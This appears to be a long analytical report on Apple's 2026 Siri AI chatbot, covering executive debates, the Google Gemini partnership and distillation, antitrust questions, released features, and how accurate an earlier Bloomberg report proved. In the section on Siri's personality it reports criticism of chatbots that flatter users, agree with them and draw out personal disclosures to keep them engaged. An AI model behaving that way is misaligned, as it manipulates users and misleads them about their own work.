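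The main weakness of the position is that built-in features cover only the tasks Apple has thought of, and people use chatbots largely for other things. The comparison with Amazon and YouTube isn't convincing either, because Apple had never run a general online shop or a site for home videos. It had encouraged people to talk to Siri since 2011, so its customers had some reason to expect Siri to hold a conversation.

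### The argument inside the company

Not all of Apple's executives agreed with what Federighi and Joswiak told the press. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, which Gurman and Drake Bennett published in May 2025, draws on interviews with unnamed employees to describe a long internal dispute.

The most committed sceptic was John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google in 2018 to lead its AI work. According to colleagues, he believed that most consumers distrusted generative AI and wanted an assistant for controlling their devices rather than tools like ChatGPT. The colleagues said this was why he never fought to build a rival to ChatGPT.

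For years Federighi resisted large investments in AI because he did not consider it central to phones and computers, and because the work would take people away from the yearly software updates. He changed his mind within a month of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after he used generative AI to write code for a personal project. He then demanded as many AI features as possible for iOS 18, but these were features inside the operating system rather than a chatbot.

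Apple was nevertheless testing a chatbot internally by 2024. Sources told Bloomberg Businessweek that, according to company data, ChatGPT was then at least 25% more accurate than Apple's chatbot on most types of query. By May 2025, some executives thought Apple's version had caught up with recent versions of ChatGPT, and some were pushing to turn Siri into a true competitor. They were probably too optimistic about the technology, since Apple later licensed a model from Google. In 2025, Apple also built Veritas, an app that let staff test the new Siri software through a text chat.

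When Federighi denied in June 2025 that a chatbot was the goal, some of his colleagues had been arguing for one since at least May. His wording left room for one, since he said only that it was not Apple's "primary" goal. When he raised the question of whether conversational tools were the most important thing for Apple to develop, he answered "time will tell". He may have been describing a plan that Apple was still debating, or protecting one that it had begun to favour. Announcing Siri features too early had just embarrassed Apple, so he had good reason to say little either way. The interviews are reliable evidence of Apple's public position, but weak evidence of what it intended to do next.

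### What pushed Apple towards a chatbot

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to The Star's *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (2026), a reprint of Gurman's January article on Campos. That figure is hard to reconcile with Giannandrea's view that consumers did not want a product like ChatGPT.

Apple could have done as Joswiak proposed and not built its own chatbot, since many of those people were already using ChatGPT on an iPhone. But Samsung, Google and several Chinese manufacturers had by then built conversational assistants deep into their phones' software. PhoneArena's *Tim Cook has months left as Apple's CEO* points out that Google's Gemini was the default assistant on the Pixel 10. A chatbot in an app cannot control an iPhone as freely as Apple's own software can, so the iPhone risked looking worse than its rivals at something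 people did every day.

Apple also had money at stake. Alphabet paid it about $20 billion a year to make Google the default search engine in Safari, and people who ask a chatbot their questions search less. In May 2025, Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the US government's case against Alphabet that Google searches on Apple devices had fallen the month before, for the first time in 22 years. He blamed AI, and said the iPhone might be irrelevant within a decade. Cue had an interest in saying so, because regulators were challenging the payments and AI competition made Google look less dominant. But he had also privately warned colleagues that AI could do to Apple what the iPhone had done to Nokia. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that an Apple chatbot would help hedge against losing the Google payments.

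OpenAI was also becoming a direct competitor. It wanted to turn ChatGPT into a kind of operating system, and was developing devices under Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. It had hired several dozen Apple engineers in the months before January 2026. A week after the Campos report, MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that at least four more AI researchers and a senior Siri executive had left Apple. These departures gave executives another reason to worry about OpenAI, but they also left Apple with fewer people to build a chatbot itself, so they probably affected how Apple built one more than whether it did.

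Most of this comes from Gurman's articles, and Gurman himself connected the pressures to the decision. Federighi mentioned none of these pressures in his public explanation in 2026.

### Who made the decision?

The change of leadership began with a meeting in early 2025, when the Siri upgrade was close to being late and Apple Intelligence had disappointed. 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple’s AI shakeup* and AppleInsider both summarise Gurman's June 2026 account of the meeting. Jeff Williams, then chief operating officer, opened it, and Federighi did most of the talking. Giannandrea was present while the group discussed his failures. Tim Cook, the chief executive, was absent, so the group had to agree on a recommendation for him.

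Mike Rockwell, who had led development of Apple's Vision Pro headset, volunteered to fix Siri. He had long wanted to. When he joined Apple in 2015, he proposed making Siri a sort of always-on "life co-pilot", but he achieved little beyond better voices.

Rockwell thought he would replace Giannandrea as head of all AI. Federighi wanted him to run only Siri, and to report to Federighi rather than Cook. Rockwell nearly withdrew, partly because he doubted that Federighi took AI seriously, but he accepted. Apple told its staff about the change on 20 March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Giannandrea kept AI research and model development but lost control of products.

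On 1 December, Apple (2025) announced that he would step down from his remaining role, act as an adviser and retire in the spring of 2026. Gurman, however, wrote in January that he had been "relieved of his role". In the same announcement, Apple named Amar Subramanya vice president of AI. Subramanya came from Microsoft after 16 years at Google, where he was head of engineering for the Gemini assistant. He took over Apple's foundation models, machine-learning research and AI safety, and he too reports to Federighi. Sabih Khan and Cue took over the remaining teams.

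By the end of 2025, Federighi was therefore in charge of both Siri and the models behind it. This made him responsible for delivering a chatbot, an idea he had rejected more publicly than any other Apple executive.

Giannandrea's loss of Siri in March 2025 mattered more to the change than his later departure, because it removed the strongest opponent of chatbots from product decisions and replaced him with someone who had wanted a more ambitious Siri for ten years. Still, three months after that, Federighi and Joswiak repeated that Apple did not want a chatbot. His departure doesn't fit the dates well as an explanation. He gave up his remaining duties seven weeks before Gurman reported that Apple was already testing Campos, which is very little time to plan and build a chatbot. Subramanya also arrived too late to have originated the idea.

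Cook's role is less clear. According to Gurman, he took an unusually close interest in AI after the failures of 2024 and 2025, and was "unilaterally making decisions" about it. But it is not known who first approved the chatbot, or when. The approval most likely came between May 2025, when some executives were still pushing for a chatbot, and the end of that year.

The arrangement may not last. John Ternus succeeded Cook as chief executive in September 2026. Two months later, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Ternus had privately pressed Federighi for a more ambitious programme. According to *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (MacRumors, 2026), Rockwell was seriously considering stepping down and might leave Apple altogether in 2027. *Bericht* (Rechsteiner, 2026), a Swiss summary of the same Gurman newsletter, reports that Subramanya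 and Sebastien Marineau-Mes, another of Federighi's deputies, would probably divide Rockwell's work.

### Was it a reversal?

Apple's executives insisted in June 2026 that they had not changed course. At a press session during WWDC, a journalist asked Federighi about the Wall Street Journal interview in which he and Joswiak had promised an integrated experience and "not a bolt-on chatbot on the side". 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all* prints his full answer. He said Apple saw Siri as a conversational tool that people used in the middle of something else, such as editing a document, rather than as a separate chatbot, "just an unintegrated place you go and chit-chat".

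He said Apple made the app because people would want to return to an earlier conversation. Apple "did go back and forth" on how to let them do that, he said, but an icon on the home screen was the most natural way to find something on an iPhone.

Rockwell's demonstration at the same session supports part of this. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026), he asked Siri what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri looked that up. The conversation opened in the Siri app only when he swiped down to read more. He never had to decide to visit a chatbot, and ChatGPT's app could not have read those messages.

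The table sets Apple's position in 2025 beside what it presented a year later.

| Position in June 2025 | What Apple presented in June 2026 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot "was never the goal" | An assistant that holds open-ended conversations | Yes |
| No app or "destination" for Apple's AI | A Siri app on the home screen | Yes |
| People who want a chatbot can use ChatGPT | Siri answers general questions itself | Largely |
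| AI should be within reach during any task | Siri opens over other apps and can use what is on screen | No |
| Life advice and therapy are not the main aim | Siri turns down friendship and romance | No, but stricter |

Most of the argument in June was about the app, which is the less important change. Siri could have become a chatbot without a public app, as Gurman's original report in January described. The more important change is that Siri can hold a conversation worth returning to, unlike a request to set a timer.

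Federighi's answer explains why Siri has an app, but not why Apple decided to build a conversational assistant after saying that this was not the goal. He avoided that question by using "chatbot" to mean something cut off from the rest of the phone. Siri AI is a chatbot by the usual definition, which doesn't depend on where the conversation takes place. His objection in 2025 was also broader than his 2026 definition, because he had questioned whether conversational tools were a priority for Apple at all, not only where they should appear.

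Apple did change its mind about whether to build a chatbot, but it kept its view of where one belongs. A reader commenting on MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App* (2026) suggested a simpler answer Federighi could have given: "we changed our mind based on consumer expectations".

### An assistant that is not a friend

Apple kept more of its old objection to chatbots in Siri's personality than anywhere else. That same week, Federighi and Joswiak spoke to the interview programme Mostly Human. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026) reports that Federighi criticised existing chatbots for trying to keep people talking, and for flattering users and agreeing with them. He said they might encourage people to reveal things about themselves, then use those things to form a bond. If someone treats Siri as a romantic partner, he said, "Siri's 100 percent not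 into that". Joswiak repeated the older argument that people should not have to become "prompt experts" to benefit from AI.

Ternus took the same position in September, when he told the French programme *Clique* that Siri will "kind of resist" attempts to create a relationship, because Apple does not want to replace human relationships (Blake, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is ‘Not Designed to Be Your Friend’*).

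Apple's business makes this position easier to hold, because the company earns most of its money from devices and gains little from longer conversations. At the June press session, Rockwell also ruled out advertisements based on what Siri learns about a user, which removes another reason to encourage people to say more. Apple does benefit if people often use Siri instead of ChatGPT, but short, useful answers may encourage that better than long chats.

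Some of this behaviour was visible within days. *Apple's upgraded Siri is built for business, won't be your AI girlfriend* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Siri could end a conversation that crossed its limits, and that some beta testers had been locked out of a thread after an inappropriate request. The lockouts are evidence that Apple enforces some limits, but flattery is harder to detect. A chatbot can refuse to flirt and still praise a bad business plan, and Federighi gave no test results to show that Siri avoids such flattery.

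He and Ternus also did not explain how Siri should treat someone who is lonely or upset and wants to talk. Such a person may not be looking for a friend or a partner. In 2025, Federighi said many people found chatbots a powerful way to gather their thoughts, and Siri AI can now hold that kind of conversation.

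## What does Google supply, and on what terms?

On 12 January 2026, nine days before the Campos report, Google (2026) published a joint statement with Apple. The companies announced a "multi-year collaboration" in which the next Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Gemini here means Google's family of AI models, not its assistant of the same name. They said that Apple, after "careful evaluation", had judged Google's technology the most capable foundation for its models.

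"Based on" could mean that Apple runs a Gemini model almost unchanged, trains one further, or uses one to train its own models. The companies didn't say which. They also didn't disclose the price, the length of the contract, the size of the models, or whether Apple could also buy from Google's competitors.

They did promise in January that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". Private Cloud Compute then ran only in Apple's data centres. Apple extended it to Google's in June, so the promise was technically kept, but few readers would have guessed that it covered Google's servers.

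### The reported price and size

The best-known figures come from a November 2025 article by Gurman, published two months before the announcement and quoted at length in MacStories' *Trying to Make Sense of the Rumored, Gemini-Powered Siri Overhaul*. Gurman reported that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times the 150 billion in Apple's own server model. Google's model would summarise information for Siri and plan how to carry out complex tasks, and Apple's models would still do some of the other work.

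A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Apple internally called the Google model "AFM v10" to disguise its origin, according to Android Authority's *Apple reportedly doesn’t want you to know Siri will be running partly* (2025). If so, the name "Apple Foundation Models" is poor evidence that Apple built a model itself.

The Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. Under a licence, Apple would pay for the right to use the model, whereas a cloud contract covers computing and related services, including access to the model. The difference could matter when the contract ends, because a customer who holds a licensed copy may be able to keep using it, while access through a cloud service would end. But Bloomberg reported that Google had adapted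 the model to run on Apple's servers, which would require Apple to have a copy, so the deal probably combines elements of a licence and a cloud contract.

Apple has since confirmed that its most capable model is hosted in Google's cloud, which fits the Financial Times report. Neither company mentioned a price when describing the arrangement in June 2026, and in July InfoQ (2026) still listed the financial terms and the amount of computing capacity as undisclosed.

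Both of Bloomberg's figures may also be out of date. The 1.2 trillion parameters referred to the model planned for iOS 26.4, and Campos was to use a more capable one. Apple has published sizes for the two models that run on its devices, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, but not for those on servers. When The Next Web wrote in June that the new Siri runs on a 1.2-trillion-parameter model, it was applying an unconfirmed figure for an earlier model to the finished product. The $1 billion figure dates from before Apple decided to use Google's servers for the chatbot. If Apple pays for the servers separately, the total is higher.

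### The other candidates

By July 2025, Apple was evaluating models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as replacements for its own, according to Bloomberg. Apple has not said publicly why it did not choose Anthropic or OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple so that it could concentrate on its own devices with Jony Ive. This is plausible, since OpenAI would have little reason to improve the iPhone if it hopes to replace it. But the explanation is also more flattering to OpenAI than losing to Google would be, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once hoped to earn billions of dollars from Apple.

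MacStories suggested in November 2025 that Google had won because it could offer both a large model and a search index, the catalogue of web pages behind a search engine. Anthropic had no search index. But Apple said in June 2026 that Siri AI gets current facts from Apple's own World Knowledge Service, so either Google's index was not decisive or Apple changed its plans.

### What Apple said in June

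Apple gave its fullest explanation on 8 June, at a talk for journalists after the WWDC keynote. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI in iOS 27* has the longest transcript. Federighi said that Apple used none of the Gemini app's code and no part of Google Assistant, and that it didn't build Siri's knowledge of the world on Google Search. He said Apple also used "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers", or any of the systems Google uses to run them.

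These denials all concern products that Google offers to others, so they would be consistent with Google having made a Gemini model specially for Apple. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) interpreted Federighi this way, reporting that Apple relies on Google models different from those Google itself uses. Federighi also called the new server models "the product of our collaboration with Google".

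Amar Subramanya, Apple's head of AI, then described the five models in AFM 3, the new generation. Four run on Apple's own chips, two on the user's device and two on Apple's servers. He said Apple trained these four on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Google's most capable models, the Gemini frontier models. His remark as reported in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* also mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the better ones. MacRumors concluded that Google's contribution to the four was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

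### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. Suppose the student must continue the text "The flight lands at six in the". An ordinary training document contains a single continuation, perhaps "evening". A teacher can give a probability for every possible word. With invented numbers, and only three words to choose from, the two models might start out like this:

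| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| evening | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| morning | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| afternoon | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The training software measures how badly the student matches the teacher, often with this formula, where the sum runs over all the possible words *w*:

loss = −Σ P_teacher(w) × ln P_student(w)

Here the loss is about 1.00. The software changes the student's parameters to reduce the loss, which reaches its minimum of about 0.68 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student has then learned that "morning" is quite likely and "afternoon" is not, which it could not have learned from the one document.

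A simpler method has the teacher write complete answers, which the student studies like any other text. Subramanya's word "outputs" fits both methods.

Either way, the student receives none of the teacher's code or parameters. It can have a different design and be small enough for a phone. But it picks up some of the teacher's knowledge and habits, and sometimes its mistakes. Much of the ability of Apple's four models could therefore come from Google, even if they contain nothing Google wrote.

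### The fifth model

The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and multi-step tasks across apps. Subramanya said its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models" and that Apple had worked with Google and Nvidia to run it on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. He did not say how Apple had made it, and he did not include it among the models refined with Gemini outputs.

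Apple's written accounts from the same day don't settle what Google supplies. On its machine-learning site, Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". They shared "a common initial foundation" before Apple specialised them, and Apple did the first and largest stage of training on Google-designed chips called TPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* credits "the technologies behind" the Gemini models. NVIDIA presents Google as a joint developer, describing the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google".

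None of them identifies the foundation that Apple's five models share. If it was a Gemini model, all five descend from Gemini, and distillation only refined them later. If Apple trained the foundation from scratch with Google's methods and chips, even Cloud Pro might contain no Gemini parameters.

Commentators have given different accounts of what Cloud Pro is. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* cites Jason Cross of Macworld, who concluded that it is essentially Google's standard model, probably with different training data. That is hard to reconcile with Federighi's denial unless different data is enough to make it a different model. DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists Cloud Pro among the models distilled from Gemini. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* likewise applies Subramanya's description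 of two server models to all three. Cloud Pro's stated quality, its hosting and Bloomberg's earlier reports are consistent with a Gemini model customised for Apple, but Apple has not confirmed that it is one.

### Is Siri AI Gemini?

AppleInsider argues that the models are "pure Apple technology", built with Google's help through distillation, and that users "never touch a drop of Google code". The first claim may be true of the four smaller models, if their common foundation was Apple's own. The second is wrong for any request that goes to Cloud Pro. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by two Google engineers (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), describes how Apple and Google jointly wrote the software that runs those servers, which also contain Google's Titan security chips.

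TechCentral.ie's *Gemini technology won't be directly built into Siri AI* (2026) makes a similar mistake in saying that the cooperation covers only model development and training methods, because Google also hosts Cloud Pro. Joux (2026) goes to the other extreme in *Apple s'associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* and calls the result white-label Gemini, meaning Google's product sold without Google's name. The table compares the common descriptions with what the companies have published.

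| Description of Siri AI | Do the documents support it? |
|---|---|
| "Built with Google" | Yes. Google helped develop the models and hosts the most capable one. |
| "Based on Gemini" | Yes, in the companies' own loose sense of January. |
| "Runs on Gemini" | Not established. It may be true of Cloud Pro. |
| "Contains no Gemini" | Not established. Apple has not identified the common foundation. |
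| "Google's Gemini assistant under another name" | No. Apple built the assistant, its app and its source of current facts. |

In late November 2026, The Information still described Siri AI as based on Google's Gemini models. That is fair, as long as readers don't take it to mean what the last row describes.

### What the dependence costs Apple

If the reported price is right, Apple pays Google about a twentieth of the $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* calls this inexpensive and credits Apple with playing the three suppliers against each other. Fortune (2026) also considered the cost attractive. The two payments buy different things, though, because Google is paying for searches on which it can sell advertising. It would be better to compare the price with what Apple would have to spend to build a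 model of the same quality alone, but nobody has published that figure.

Apple has to pay to run the models as well as develop them, and the running cost grows with use. It sets daily limits on some features, including image generation, because they need powerful server models (Apple, 2026). Most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service, include higher limits, so some heavy users already pay part of the cost.

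Apple's bargaining position is harder to judge. Olson (2026) warns in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google's Android is the main alternative to the iPhone's software, and Google could ask for more money at renewal or keep its best models for its own assistant. Fortune found it worrying that Apple, which prefers to make the important parts of its products itself, had needed first OpenAI and then Google. But Apple has leverage too, because Google wants to keep its place in Safari and Apple decides what appears on the iPhone. Google's leverage depends largely on the length of the contract and what happens when it expires, neither of which is public.

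Apple could replace some parts of the arrangement more easily than others. The interface, the search of personal data and the connections to apps all belong to Apple, and Gurman reported in January that Apple was designing the chatbot so that it could change the underlying model. Apple could probably keep running the four smaller models after the deal ended, unless the contract forbids it. They would slowly fall behind without a new teacher model, but another company's model could serve as one.

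Cloud Pro would be harder to move. Other cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips, but Cloud Pro's security design also relies on Google's Titan chip, so Apple would have to rebuild and recheck part of the system elsewhere. Apple has kept its own servers running alongside Google's, according to InfoQ, and could send more requests there. In Apple's own tests on text, Cloud Pro scored only about 10% higher for overall satisfaction than AFM 3 Cloud, the general model on Apple's servers. Losing Google's servers would therefore hurt the hardest tasks most and leave much of Siri AI working.

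### The antitrust objection

Two weeks after the joint statement, Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School argued in Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) that the deal resembled the one that made Google the default search engine on Apple's devices. In 2024, a federal judge found Google's default search agreements anticompetitive because hardly anyone switched to another search engine, even though users were free to. Early reports described the Gemini deal as non-exclusive too. Singh doubted that this would help much, because users can change their search engine but it was unclear whether anyone could change the model underneath Siri.

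Singh also expected the deal to give Apple less reason to develop a competing model. In the search case, the court had found that Google's payments discouraged Apple from building a search engine. Microsoft once offered Apple all the revenue from its Bing search engine, and Apple still concluded that no price would justify a switch.

Singh argues that a model which shapes what people read and create is closer to a search engine or an operating system than to a component like a camera lens. Defenders can make the lens comparison because nobody expects to choose the supplier of an iPhone's lens. Singh concedes that the deal had caused no clear harm, since most people still reach AI through separate apps or a browser, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were competing vigorously. But US monopoly law requires evidence of harm, and by the time that appears, the market may be very hard to repair.

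The product Apple released weakens the comparison with search. As the default search engine, Google received users' queries, showed users advertisements under its own name and paid Apple for that position. Siri AI doesn't carry the Gemini name or depend on Google Search, and Apple says nobody can read the requests that Google's servers process. Apple reportedly pays Google for the models.

Singh's point about incentives doesn't depend on any of this. Despite the deal, Apple still develops models and does original research on them. But Anthropic and OpenAI have for now lost the chance to supply the main models behind Siri AI, and Apple has less reason to pay for a frontier model of its own while it can get Google's help for a reported $1 billion a year.

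## What did Apple release, and how accurate was the report?

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and gave developers a test version the same day for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro, with the Apple Watch to follow in a later test version. In 2024, Apple had shown personalized Siri on stage but hadn't let anyone outside the company try it. According to iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27’s New Siri AI Features Arrive?* (2026), journalists didn't even get a staged demonstration that year, whereas nearly everything in the 2026 keynote was already in the first test version of iOS 27.

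Developers still had to join a waitlist for Siri AI by tapping "Try New Siri" in the Siri settings. Until Apple let them in, their phones ran classic Siri with the glowing border from iOS 26. Some waited up to a week, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026). A public test version was out by 15 July, when Smith (2026) assessed it in *iOS 27 preview*.

Apple released iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27 Golden Gate to everyone on 14 September, as Holt (2026) reported in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*. The operating systems were finished, but Siri AI was still in beta, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026). Gurman had predicted the beta label just before WWDC. The original Siri kept its beta label for two years after its 2011 debut, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27*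 (2026), so it is hard to tell from the label when Apple will consider Siri AI finished.

The waitlist came back for the public release. MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) addressed readers who had installed iOS 27 and were wondering where the new Siri was. Apple had planned to show each user an estimated wait, adjust it to demand and capacity, and send a notification when Siri AI was ready, which suggests that Apple was rationing server capacity. It dropped the waitlist in early November. On 6 November, more than seven weeks after iOS 27 came out, Chawake (2026) reported in *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* that eligible users could download the assistant immediately.

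### Updates since September

Siri AI worked only in English at first, and at its September iPhone event Apple promised five more languages for October, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month*. Apple (2026) announced more languages on 26 October, the day it released iOS 27.2.

*Everything new in iOS 27.2* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the update also brought Suggested Actions to Messages. Apple had shown these one-tap suggestions in June. For example, if a friend asks for photos from a trip, Messages can find likely ones. The original iOS 27 release notes, reproduced in iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), list suggestions for Mail but not for Messages, so the Messages suggestions seem to have come six weeks late. Another feature shown in June, which replaces weak passwords automatically, was still missing in late November, when Apple described it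 as coming in a future update.

The next update, iOS 27.3, changes more of Siri AI itself. Hardy (2026) reports in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* that the first test version, from 3 November, let developers start connecting their apps to the assistant. *Új nyelvekkel bővült a Siri AI az iOS 27.3-ban* (iTouch.hu, 2026), a Hungarian report, lists four new languages, for a total of ten. That total fits with the other six being English and the five languages promised for October. A second test version two weeks later let Siri use health data and the full web page open in Safari. Levytam (2026), in *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2*, also reported daily AI limits that depend on the user's iCloud+ plan.

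On 22 November, *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still listed these improvements as upcoming. The public version of Siri AI therefore had fewer languages and fewer connections to other apps than the November headlines might suggest.

### What can a user do with it?

On an iPhone, users start Siri AI by saying "Siri" or "Hey Siri", pressing the side button, or swiping down from the Dynamic Island to open the Search or Ask bar. They can speak or type. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* describes an interface very close to the design Bloomberg reported on 12 May, in which a swipe on a short answer opens a conversation. A "+" button adds images or documents.

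Many of the requests in MacRumors' guide are for things people would otherwise search for by hand, such as the door code a friend texted or the lease a landlord emailed last month. Others need information from the web, like a five-day plan for Lisbon or a substitute for buttermilk. Users can also ask Siri about whatever is on the screen, for instance by having it translate a menu or explain a chart.

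Siri AI can also act on the answers if the app involved supports it. It can move a meeting to Thursday, or give directions to the post office with a stop for coffee on the way. One request can contain several tasks. In Apple's example, someone gets a text about a potluck, discusses with Siri what to bring, and then has it add a recipe to Notes.

The Siri app keeps old conversations, which users can search and pin. It syncs them through iCloud, so a conversation started on a Mac can continue on an iPhone. All Things How reports that users can also set their history to expire after a chosen period.

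Siri works somewhat differently on Apple's other devices:

- **iPad and Mac:** Siri AI is part of Spotlight. Users can also control-click a file, an image or some text to ask about it.
- **Apple Watch:** Users can start a conversation from the wrist, or resume a recent one when the watch suggests it.
- **Vision Pro:** Siri appears as a 3D object that users can place in the room. They look at it and start speaking.
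- **Cars and headphones:** Siri AI works through CarPlay, Apple's system for car displays, and through AirPods.

The iPhone's camera has a Siri mode. Users point the phone at something and tap the shutter button, and Siri answers questions about it or offers an action. For example, it can estimate a meal's nutritional content or split a restaurant bill, though bill splitting relies on Apple's US payment service. On the iPad, users take a screenshot and can circle an item with a finger or an Apple Pencil. The Mac has a keyboard shortcut for selecting part of the display.

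In almost any text field, users can also ask Siri to draft text from a description, make changes, or give feedback on what they've written. In Mail and Messages, Siri imitates how the user normally writes to that recipient, so someone who sends their manager short bullet points will get a draft in short bullet points. According to the release notes, Siri may also reuse phrases from earlier conversations with the same person.

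### Which devices run Siri AI?

The table combines Apple's June requirements with later release notes. The last column shows which devices run Apple's strongest on-device model.

| Device | Runs Siri AI | Runs the strongest on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, all iPhone 16 models and later | iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro models and later |
| iPad | iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, models with an M1 chip or later | M4 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
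| Mac | MacBook Neo, models with an M1 chip or later | M3 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby | None |

In October, Apple also announced an Apple TV 4K that supports Siri AI, according to MacRumors.

For Siri, the stronger model mainly improves speech. It provides more expressive voices with adjustable pace and tone, and makes dictation more accurate on phones, tablets and Macs. The standard iPhone 17 is not on Apple's list of devices that support this model, although it is newer than some Macs and iPads that are. Its owners still get Siri AI's conversations, app and actions.

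Many people have iOS 27 without Siri AI, probably most often because their phone is too old. iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. Every iPhone 11, 12, 13 and 14, as well as the ordinary iPhone 15, keeps classic Siri.

Language is another reason, because Siri AI supports far fewer languages than the 16 that Apple Intelligence does. In October, someone in Istanbul with a new iPhone set to Turkish could use some of Apple's other AI features but not the new Siri. Users also have to turn on Apple Intelligence, and until November they had to get through the waitlist. Apple does not offer Siri AI in China. It also withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the European Union, as Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) confirms.

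### The January report against the product

The claims below come from Gurman's article of 21 January 2026, except the one about help with coding, which MacRumors and others added in their summaries. "Not confirmed" means that Apple's feature lists don't mention the ability as part of Siri AI, though Siri AI may still have it.

| Claim | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apple shows it in June and releases it in September | Correct | Announced 8 June, released 14 September |
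| Built into the iPhone, iPad and Mac | Correct | Also on the Apple Watch and Vision Pro |
| Replaces the existing Siri | Partly correct | Older devices keep classic Siri |
| Works by voice and text | Correct | Users can speak or type |
| Google develops a custom model | Broadly correct | Both companies confirm joint work, but not how much of Gemini is in it |
| May run on Google's servers | Correct | Google hosts the most capable model |
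| Searches the web and answers general questions | Correct | Apple calls this "broad world knowledge" |
| Uses what is on the screen | Correct | Users can ask about text, images and documents |
| Works inside Apple's apps | Largely correct | Apple names Mail, Messages, Photos and Music, but not Podcasts, TV or Xcode |
| Analyses uploaded files | Correct | Users can attach documents to a conversation |
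| Generates images | Not confirmed | Apple put its image generator in a separate app |
| Helps with coding | Not confirmed | Apple lists only related tools in Safari and Shortcuts |
| Changes device settings | Not confirmed | Apple lists actions in apps, not settings |
| Memory of past conversations | No forecast to check | Gurman reported that Apple was undecided |
| May replace Spotlight | Partly correct | Replaced on the iPhone, combined with Siri on the iPad and Mac |
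| No separate app for customers | Wrong | Siri has its own app |
| Personalized Siri arrives first, in iOS 26.4 | Wrong | Its features arrived with the chatbot in iOS 27 |
| The rest of iOS 27 is mainly fixes and speed | Partly correct | Apple also added major photo, web and parental features |

**Image generation.** Gurman claimed that the chatbot would make images, but Apple presents its image generator, Image Playground, as a separate Apple Intelligence feature. The new version on the iPhone is much better than the old one. It makes photorealistic pictures on Apple's servers and marks them with a hidden watermark. A reader who gave Siri and Google's Gemini assistant the same prompts commented on MacRumors' guide that Gemini had "much better image generation capabilities", which could mean that Siri's images were worse or that it made none.

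**Coding.** Siri AI can probably write a short program, since language models generally can, but Apple doesn't advertise this. The closest features are in other apps. Safari can build an extension from a description, such as a button for saving and rating recipes, and Shortcuts can build an automation the same way. Both let people create small pieces of software without knowing how to code, which is different from helping a programmer in Xcode.

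The report's claim about files was largely accurate. Users can attach a document to a conversation, ask Siri to find one they already have, or ask about one that is open.

**Memory.** Siri AI saves conversations so the user can reopen them, but that doesn't show whether it learns from them. It also imitates the user's writing style, but it draws on messages to other people to do this, so the imitation doesn't show that it learns from conversations with Siri either.

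Gurman was probably right that the chatbot would be able to change settings, but this is weak evidence that his sources were reliable. Classic Siri could already do things like turn on Bluetooth, and it would have been strange for Apple to remove such commands.

### How good was the report?

The report was accurate about most of what the assistant would do, but much less accurate about how Apple would deliver it. Some of the correct claims deserve less credit than others. The dates were easy to guess because Apple shows new software every June and releases it every September, and Google's involvement had become public nine days before the article appeared.

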